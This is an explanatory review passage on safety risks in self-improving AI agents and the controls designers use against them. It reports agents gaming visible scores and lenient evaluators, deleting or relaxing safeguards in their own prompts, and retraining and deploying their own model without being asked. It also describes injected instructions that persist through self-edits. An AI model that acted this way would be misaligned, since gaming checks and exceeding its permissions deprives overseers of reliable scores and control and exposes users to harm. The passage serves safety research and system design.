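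*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) presents a larger study of false gains, in which the visible score rises without any gain on realistic tests. It covers thousands of attempts by agents running on three frontier models. False gains occurred in 73.8% of the attempts to speed up kernels and 46.8% of the attempts to improve algorithms. Their share grew from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100. Prompting agents to criticise their own work cut false gains on kernels by 17 to 19 points in some cases, but it did not consistently help with algorithms and sometimes made the problem worse.

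These agents edited other programs rather than themselves, and some of their false gains may be ordinary overfitting. Still, long optimization made the problem worse here, while the later agents in AIDE² had fewer false gains. A likely reason is that the agents in this study could see the score they were optimizing, while AIDE² used hidden scores to decide which rewrites to keep. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

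### Learning that refunds bring high ratings

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term misevolution for harmful changes that result from a system's self-improvement. They looked for it in the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which the system carries out its steps).

In one experiment, a customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B went through 100 rounds of simulated conversations and saved its experiences to memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, though ten requests are too few to measure the change precisely. According to the logs, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, which may explain the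 change.

The researchers then wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and the feedback on them. Seven leading models of 2025 often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when it harmed the user or the business. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. On average, the models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases with the memories and in none without them. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, lowered the rate to 51.4%.

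In these cases, the agent learned to pursue the wrong objective because good feedback was only a rough sign of good service. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the rates measure how readily a model follows a misleading history, not how often ordinary work would produce such a history.

### Useful edits with harmful side effects

An edit can also achieve its purpose but weaken a safeguard that nobody was trying to change. Shao and colleagues tested two coding agents. One ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had spent three rounds drawing general lessons from software repairs. The other ran on Qwen2.5-72B and had been optimized for programming exercises over 20 rounds by AFlow, a method that rearranges an agent's workflow. Neither process involved harmful tasks. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful programs. The last column shows the results after they added a short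 instruction about how to treat memories or about safety.

| Edited part | Response to harmful requests | Before editing | After editing | With an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Counting only refusals makes the memory result look worse than it is. After the edits, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in about 25% of cases, so many of the lost refusals did not lead to a working harmful program.

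The optimized workflow generated three solutions to each task and chose the best, which is a sensible way to write better code. But the selection step favored the most complete answer even when the request was harmful. In one example, it chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation. Even before optimization, the workflow carried out more than half of the harmful requests.

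Tools can fail when an agent reuses them in a new setting. In one example, an agent built a tool that correctly removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details from customer records. The agent later used it on medical records without checking whether they needed different rules, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could help someone identify a patient.

In one study, eight models were tested on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to create a tool, and the second called for a similar tool where security mattered. The agents acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, depending on the model. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary check. These figures don't show how much of the unsafe behavior came from reusing tools, because a model that wrote new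 code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

Agents also adopted dangerous tools written by other people. Shao and colleagues hid harmful code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples. When they asked agents to turn these projects into tools, the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. Explicitly telling it to check for safety raised its refusal rate to 69.0%. The experiment tested how well models inspect code before an edit, and the harmful code came from an outsider.

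### Small losses that add up

In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them, which changes its weights. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way for 200 steps and tested their responses to harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually over the 200 steps, with no sudden collapse like the customer service agent's.

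Researchers tested several models before and after training on self-generated data, and every one became less safe. One was a 70-billion-parameter model trained on planning tasks in environments created by a system called AgentGen. Another method, SEAgent, trains a computer-using agent on tasks that get harder as it improves. After this training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided. It got worse in most of the risk categories the researchers measured.

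Safety declined even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One plausible reason is that this kind of training rewards a model for completing tasks but never for refusing them, and its updates can alter the weights that produce refusals.

Such a decline is easy to miss. If each round of training lowers the share of safe responses by half a percentage point, the drop is too small to notice in a test of a few hundred requests, but after 20 rounds the loss is 10 points. It would help to compare each version with the best earlier one, as RRSI does, if the comparison also covered safety.

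The researchers tried to reverse the damage with a short period of safety training. In a 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, this raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below the level before self-training. That model began as a base model, which has not yet had the usual training in how to respond to users, so the result may be weak evidence of how well a finished assistant would keep its safety training. The AgentGen model is more relevant because it started from a version of Llama 3.1 that had already learned to follow instructions.

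### Comparing with an agent that never changed

Unedited agents also make unsafe mistakes, so a drop in average safety does not show which failures an edit caused. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify those failures by giving the same tasks to an agent that can edit itself and to one that can't.

The benchmark simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances, health records and other files. It has 48 sequences of ten tasks. During the first five tasks of each sequence, one of two agents may edit its operating rules, its memory procedures or its tools, depending on the sequence. The researchers then switch off editing and give both agents five safety tests, all of which they can complete without doing anything unsafe.

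An agent helping a user prepare for a medical appointment may need details from the calendar, an email and an insurance record. It could reasonably learn to gather everything relevant. If it then applied the same rule to a request from the user's employer, it could reveal private medical information.

A failure counts as a result of self-modification only if the edited agent behaves unsafely, the unedited agent stays safe, and a language model judges that an earlier edit led to the failure. The last condition matters because the edited agent can fail while the unedited one passes by chance alone. If both agents had an independent 30% chance of failing a test, this would happen in 21% of pairs (0.3 × 0.7). The comparison therefore relies heavily on the judge unless the researchers run each pair many times.

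The researchers tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The edited agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the unedited agents failed none, largely because of how the tests were chosen. The researchers first kept only tests that the unedited agent passed, then revised them up to five times to find versions that only the edited agent would fail. The results therefore do not estimate how often self-editing causes harm.

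A fairer comparison includes every version of a task that the search produced. The edited agents behaved unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unedited agents in 833 (24.3%). Only the edited agent behaved unsafely on 514 tasks, and only the unedited one did on 242. The difference is much too large to be chance if the attempts are independent, but many of the tasks were revisions of one another, so they may not be. The search also favoured tasks that made the edited agent look worse, so the gap of about 8 percentage points may still exaggerate the effect.

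The edited agents were also more useful, completing 47.2% of the final safety-test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unedited agents. Some of their extra safety failures may come from doing more, since an agent that never finds a medical record can't send it to the wrong person.

| Model or edited part | Safety tests that only the edited agent failed |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40.8% |
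| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30.0% |
| Tools and skills | 55.8% |
| Operating rules | 38.8% |
| Memory procedures | 37.1% |

Failure rates depended on the combination of model and edited part. Memory edits led to failures in 70.0% of tests with Kimi K2.5 but 18.8% with Grok 4.3. Kimi K2.5 also revised the tasks and judged the results for all three models, and it may have been especially good at finding its own weaknesses. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know whether they would make the same mistakes.

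Edits to tools did the most damage, perhaps because a tool repeats a mistake every time an agent uses it. One edited tool hid private details only if the agent asked it to, when it should have hidden them by default. Edits to operating rules often went wrong by turning an instruction for one task into something the agent should "always" do. Memory edits tended to lose information about when or where a fact applied.

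Kimi K2.5's reasoning also changed. Das and colleagues had another model mark the points in 480 traces where a risk appeared, such as an unsupported claim or an unnecessary private detail. The unedited agent left 27.8% of these risks unresolved, and the edited agent left 46.6%. The edited agent also overrode a safety boundary in 39.2% of its traces, compared with 20.8% for the unedited agent. When a faulty tool causes the harm, however, the reasoning may look safe.

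The comparison can link a failure to the editing process as a whole, but not to a specific edit. Das and colleagues say that would require an agent that differs from the edited one in only one rule, memory or tool. They also allowed each agent to change only one part of its harness, so the study doesn't show how edits to several parts might interact.

### Unrequested retraining and lasting attacks

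In all these systems, researchers had set up the editing process. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, describes an agent that modified a model without being told to. In controlled experiments, the security company gave a coding agent a routine software maintenance task. The agent retrained the model behind the software and deployed the new version. Future copies of the agent would run on the same model, so the retraining changed them too.

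This was possible because the agent could access the model's weights, had tools for training it and could install a replacement. Irregular also showed that training started by an agent can remove a model's learned refusals, but this doesn't mean that every unrequested retraining would make a model less safe.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a June 2026 survey by Lin, Deng and colleagues, argues that self-editing can also make a temporary attack permanent. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page might normally affect an agent only until the session ends, but it can affect later sessions if the agent saves it as a lesson or builds it into a tool.

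Researchers compared two open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes. Self-editing was added to OpenClaw but is part of Hermes's basic design. In tests on Hermes, the effects of all 40 attacks persisted through its self-editing process, and its security scanner blocked only one attempt. The researchers chose these attacks to probe the system's defences, so the results don't show how often Hermes would face such attacks in ordinary use.

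## How can designers keep self-edits within their intentions?

Irregular's coding agent could not have retrained its own model if the weights had been out of its reach. But an agent that can't edit anything can't improve, so designers have to choose which parts to protect and find other ways to control edits to the rest.

### Parts the system cannot edit

Lenat protected a small body of EURISKO's code after a rule took credit for other rules' discoveries. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) turns that decision into a general design. It describes a research agent with an editable "genome" and a fixed "kernel". The genome holds anything the agent might have a good reason to change, such as its prompts, tools, skills and notes. The kernel holds anything that would let the agent change its own grade, including the scoring programs, the acceptance rule, the spending limits and the history of earlier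 versions. The kernel also keeps its own record of tool calls, so the agent gains nothing by inventing a log of successful tests.

A safety check is much weaker if the system can edit it because, as Lin, Deng and colleagues point out, it becomes one more thing for the system to optimize. Metagoals and corrigibility would have to shape the system's goals, whereas a protected file works whatever those goals are, as long as the system can't get around the protection.

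Agents can still exploit a protected evaluator if its scoring is lenient, as the Infinity Machine's agents did four times. In one task, they had to add ten-digit numbers using the smallest neural network they could. An agent moved four of the network's five weights into the program's code as constants, and the scorer counted only the remaining one. The experiments provide little evidence about long series of self-edits, because only one edit to the genome reached the acceptance rule. That edit raised the main score from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the running cost, so the kernel rejected it.

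Permissions need protection too, and a fixed list may not be enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do anything the package can do, so the approved scope no longer describes the running agent. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes rejecting any edit that needs permissions outside an approved set. That rule would have stopped the support agent from installing a refund tool whose login also allowed changes to orders. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) adds that a new version should stay in quarantine until independent evidence supports it. The new version's own report can count as evidence but can't activate it.

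### Safeguards that seem unnecessary

Safety instructions are harder to protect because they often sit in the same prompts that the agent needs to edit. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied what happens when a system can delete them. The agent's notes contained login details, some of which belonged to other users, and its prompt had four safeguards against using the wrong login. For example, one named the owner of each login, and another told the agent to check a login against the requester's own.

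Either safeguard was enough by itself, so deleting one had almost no visible effect. Deletions caused new misuse in 1.6% of runs when the remaining safeguards were still sufficient, and in 42.2% when they weren't. An acceptance rule based only on present behaviour can therefore allow several deletions before anything goes wrong.

In most of their experiments, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard per round and recorded whether the acceptance rule allowed it. A rule that accepted any higher score on 40 tasks left the agent unprotected in five of six runs, compared with none of six for a rule that required a statistically significant gain.

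That protection failed when a safeguard really reduced task success. In a simulated maintenance service, one safeguard told the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it, and the researchers slowed the work by making some owners not reply. When this reduced task success by 15 percentage points, the significance rule kept all six agents protected with 20 tasks per test, but none with 40. The larger test measured the drop in task success more precisely but was no better at measuring the safeguard's benefit.

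The damage from a self-edit may appear only when something else changes, such as the underlying model. One edited agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs with its usual model and in 57.5% with a weaker one. Freezing the safety text preserved the overlapping safeguards, and so did a test that removed each safeguard in turn and checked that the others still prevented harm.

But freezing the marked rules does not prevent every failure. GEPA kept every safety rule word for word in three runs, yet two of the three final prompts led the weaker model to misuse logins. When a model could rewrite the prompt freely, it rarely deleted a safeguard outright. Seven of the ten edits to safety text that passed the acceptance rule relaxed a check instead.

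### When a test needs repair

Designers can't freeze every test, because some tests are wrong and others go out of date. But if the evolver can edit tests freely, as Lin and colleagues allow in A-Evolve, it can also weaken them.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement called HASE. The system may edit a local evaluator, which scores its work during training. It may not edit a second evaluator outside the harness, which the researchers assume is always right. HASE consults the outside evaluator from time to time and saves any solution on which the two evaluators disagree. The system earns a reward for changing the local evaluator only when the two disagree, and HASE keeps the change only if it corrects more of the saved cases without causing errors on others.

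In one experiment on packing circles into a square, the researchers deliberately started with a local evaluator that didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stayed inside the square. The system soon found an invalid packing that scored 35.5 locally and zero externally, and HASE added both missing checks. Later the system exploited the new overlap check, which allowed errors of up to 10⁻⁸ when the task allowed only 10⁻¹², and HASE tightened the check. The final score of 2.636 matched the result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms.

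Luo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the saved cases doesn't show that the evaluator will be right about new ones. The method also needs a trustworthy outside evaluator, which is available in geometry but not in customer support. The company with the support agent could create a rough substitute by phoning a random sample of customers each month. If the evaluator had marked a ticket as solved and the customer disagreed, that ticket would become a new test case. Luo and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed in their finance experiment because they consider financial evaluators too complex or risky to repair automatically.

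A change to a test still needs approval. The Infinity Machine normally doesn't use a new scoring program until a person approves it. In its autonomous mode, three checks replace the person. The kernel runs the program on cases with known answers, one agent tries to get invalid solutions accepted, and another agent checks the final result without seeing the program.

In three autonomous runs, these checks caught a task based on an outdated record but passed another whose scoring was reversed. The checks tested whether the program recognised valid solutions, but not whether it ranked them correctly. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task, but cancelled that run before any agent started work. Three runs are too few to compare people with machines, but they show that several independent checks can all miss the same error.

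A sensible approach would be to let the system propose changes to a test but have a person approve them before any edit to the agent depends on them. In the latency example, the evolver misread seconds as milliseconds in both the parser and its test. A reviewer who saw the two together might notice only that they agreed, but would have a better chance of spotting the wrong unit if shown the test alone, beside a raw log line.

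### Reviewing and reversing edits

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a person's approval before it installs any self-edit. MOSS rewrites the source code of agent frameworks such as OpenClaw. It collects parts of real conversations that went badly, and a coding agent diagnoses the problem, plans a repair and writes it. Separate steps review the plan and the code. MOSS then runs the new version on the failed tasks in an isolated environment. If the results are good enough, it notifies the user, who can read the plan, the code changes and the scores before deciding whether to install the new version.

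After installation, MOSS checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three checks in a row succeed, the change becomes permanent. Otherwise, MOSS restores the last version known to work.

In the case study, MOSS added 177 lines of code and removed one, and the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. The same tasks had prompted the edit, so this isn't a held-out result. The installation was also approved automatically, so the experiment provides no evidence about what a user would notice.

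The health checks cover only whether the software is running and responding, so a support agent that gave the wrong refund deadline would pass all of them. Rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code did. MOSS keeps the user's memory and other data when it changes versions, so a bad lesson that the new version saved could still affect the old one after a rollback.

An edit is easier to review when it comes with a prediction of what it will fix. In the Infinity Machine, an agent that proposes an edit to the genome must state the evidence for it, the cause of the problem and the failures the edit should fix. The kernel compares these predictions with the results, and uses an editing agent less often if its predictions are repeatedly wrong.

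A reliable record of self-edits also helps. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent should need a person's approval to change an installed skill. A log that reveals tampering would record each request, whether approved or refused. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) suggests storing each self-edit as an event, so that engineers can replay a task as it ran before the edit and see where the behaviour diverged. The paper does not test this idea on a self-improving agent.

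Agents can soon make so many edits that human review becomes difficult. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 2,306 rules for themselves over 16 runs, and an automatic acceptance rule kept 1,244 of them. Reviewing just the accepted rules would take a person about 104 hours at five minutes each.

Reading the rules might not have been enough anyway. The system rejected 383 rules after replaying earlier tasks, including 211 that fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. Many of those 211 would probably look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only the original failure.

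None of these studies measured how many harmful self-edits human reviewers catch, but a few cases are encouraging. For example, a readable record helped Sakana AI's researchers discover the removed markers. In two of the Infinity Machine's four cases of exploited scoring, the agents had described the trick in their reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. Ganesan would have caught both by reading the reports sooner, but was running fourteen problems in six days.

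Reviewers can save their attention for the riskiest edits, such as those that affect tests, permissions or safety instructions. The Infinity Machine also holds back any edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar rule might have flagged the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that reached a perfect score by removing markers, but it would miss cheating that raised the score by only 0.05. *Layered Mutability* (2026) recommends reviewing each part of an agent as often as it changes, so an agent that rewrites its memory every day needs that memory reviewed daily.

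### Small losses and the original system

Edits that each pass review can still do harm together. Tayebati and colleagues compared agents that accumulated rules with unmodified ones on the same tasks. In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna with the rules scored 1.7 points higher than the unmodified agent over the first quarter of the tasks and 1.6 points lower over the last, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every permanent rule had passed its own test. A further check replayed stored cases with all the rules active, but it was designed to detect drops of at least 5 points in individual cases, not a small decline spread over many tasks.

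Safety can decline in the same way. Suppose designers test an agent on 1,000 harmful requests, and the original version refuses all of them. Ten edits then each reduce the number of refusals by 1%, and each passes because the acceptance rule tolerates a loss of up to 2% compared with the previous version.

| After edit | Requests refused | Loss from previous version | Loss from original |
|---|---|---|---|
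| 1 | 990 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 980 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 970 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 951 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 904 | 1% | 9.6% |

All ten edits pass, and the final agent no longer refuses 96 of the requests. If the rule also capped the total loss from the original at 2%, it would reject the third edit. The total loss is also easier to measure. In a test of 200 requests, one edit changes about two answers, which could easily be chance, but all ten together change about 19.

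Real losses per step can be much smaller than this. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), three models initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests, but their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps of self-training. That is at most about 0.1 points per step on average, a twentieth of the tolerance in the example. These models had already learned to follow instructions, unlike the base model that Shao and colleagues tried to repair. Waiting is unlikely to restore the lost safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents every 20 steps as they learned from harmless tasks, and none returned to its initial level of safety.

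Designers have to measure the total change from the original agent themselves, because a statistical guarantee for each edit doesn't keep that total small. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) limits the share of accepted updates that lower the score by a chosen amount or more, but it compares each update only with the previous version, so smaller losses can add up. Cai and colleagues do limit the total change under their Two-Gate rule, but the limit is very loose. For example, if an agent fails 40% of its tasks and the rule requires a gain of 7 points, tolerates a change of 5 points on retained tasks, and has error bounds of 2 points, the formula allows any amount of change after two edits.

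They also need to vary the conditions of the test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of updates can keep raising an agent's score on a timed test while its true ability falls. Suppose an agent can solve 18 of 20 tasks, ten of them within a minute. Each update brings one more task under a minute but leaves the agent unable to solve two of the slower ones. After two updates, the agent can solve 12 tasks within a minute but only 14 in total. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

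Old test results can become misleading when the rules change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models improve programs that check permissions before acting. Some programs saved time by reusing the result of an earlier check. This was safe until the researchers introduced permissions that could disappear without triggering a new check. Selection based on the old scores kept unsafe programs in 22 of 48 runs, even though each of those runs had a correct program in its archive. When the researchers reran the tests and continued from the new scores, no run ended with a program that was unsafe on the main tests, but three runs ended with programs that were unsafe on a separate set of tests.

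If the current version fails its tests, rejecting every replacement that also fails leaves the faulty version running. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend going back to an earlier version only if it passes the current tests, and pausing the agent if none does. MOSS's "last known good" version has been shown to run, but that alone doesn't show it is safe under new rules.

When a decline appears, designers need to know what caused it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends repeating a fixed set of safety tests and recording both rejected and accepted edits. If most proposed edits were harmless but the acceptance rule kept choosing the unsafe ones, the rule needs fixing more than the editor does.

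### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators already deal with products that change after assessment. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

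Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the exception, describes this learning as the system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions. It lists a change of software architecture among the changes that may require a new assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act, so providers should check the amended text for their current duties.

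The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a similar route for medical devices that use AI. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assess their effects. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

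This approach suits narrow self-edits well. A plan could let the latency agent update field names in its parser, provided the new parser gives the right answers on a set of known logs. It could also require the agent to restore the old parser if errors increase. A person can assess these terms before the first edit.

The EU exception and the FDA's plans are both for changes that someone has specified, so they are a poor fit for open-ended self-editing, which gets much of its value from changes that nobody foresaw. MOSS can rewrite the code that routes messages and decides which tools run, which may well count as a change of architecture. A plan that permitted "any edit that passes our tests" instead of listing the changes seems unlikely to qualify, and it would also permit every harmful edit that the tests miss.

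The boundary remains uncertain in Europe. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of companies preparing for the Act complains that the definition of a substantial modification is vague. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that an agent's intended purpose can be hard to determine. If an agent's purpose is unclear, it is also hard to tell whether an edit has changed it.

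Designers could make a broader plan workable by limiting the total change in behaviour. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied how to measure this change in modified general-purpose models, for example by asking the original and modified models the same questions and comparing their answers. A plan for the support agent could let it revise its refund instructions until its answers to a fixed set of questions differed from the assessed version's by more than an agreed amount. A person would then have to assess it again. Without such a limit, ten edits that each stay within the approved range could produce an agent that nobody would have approved at the start.
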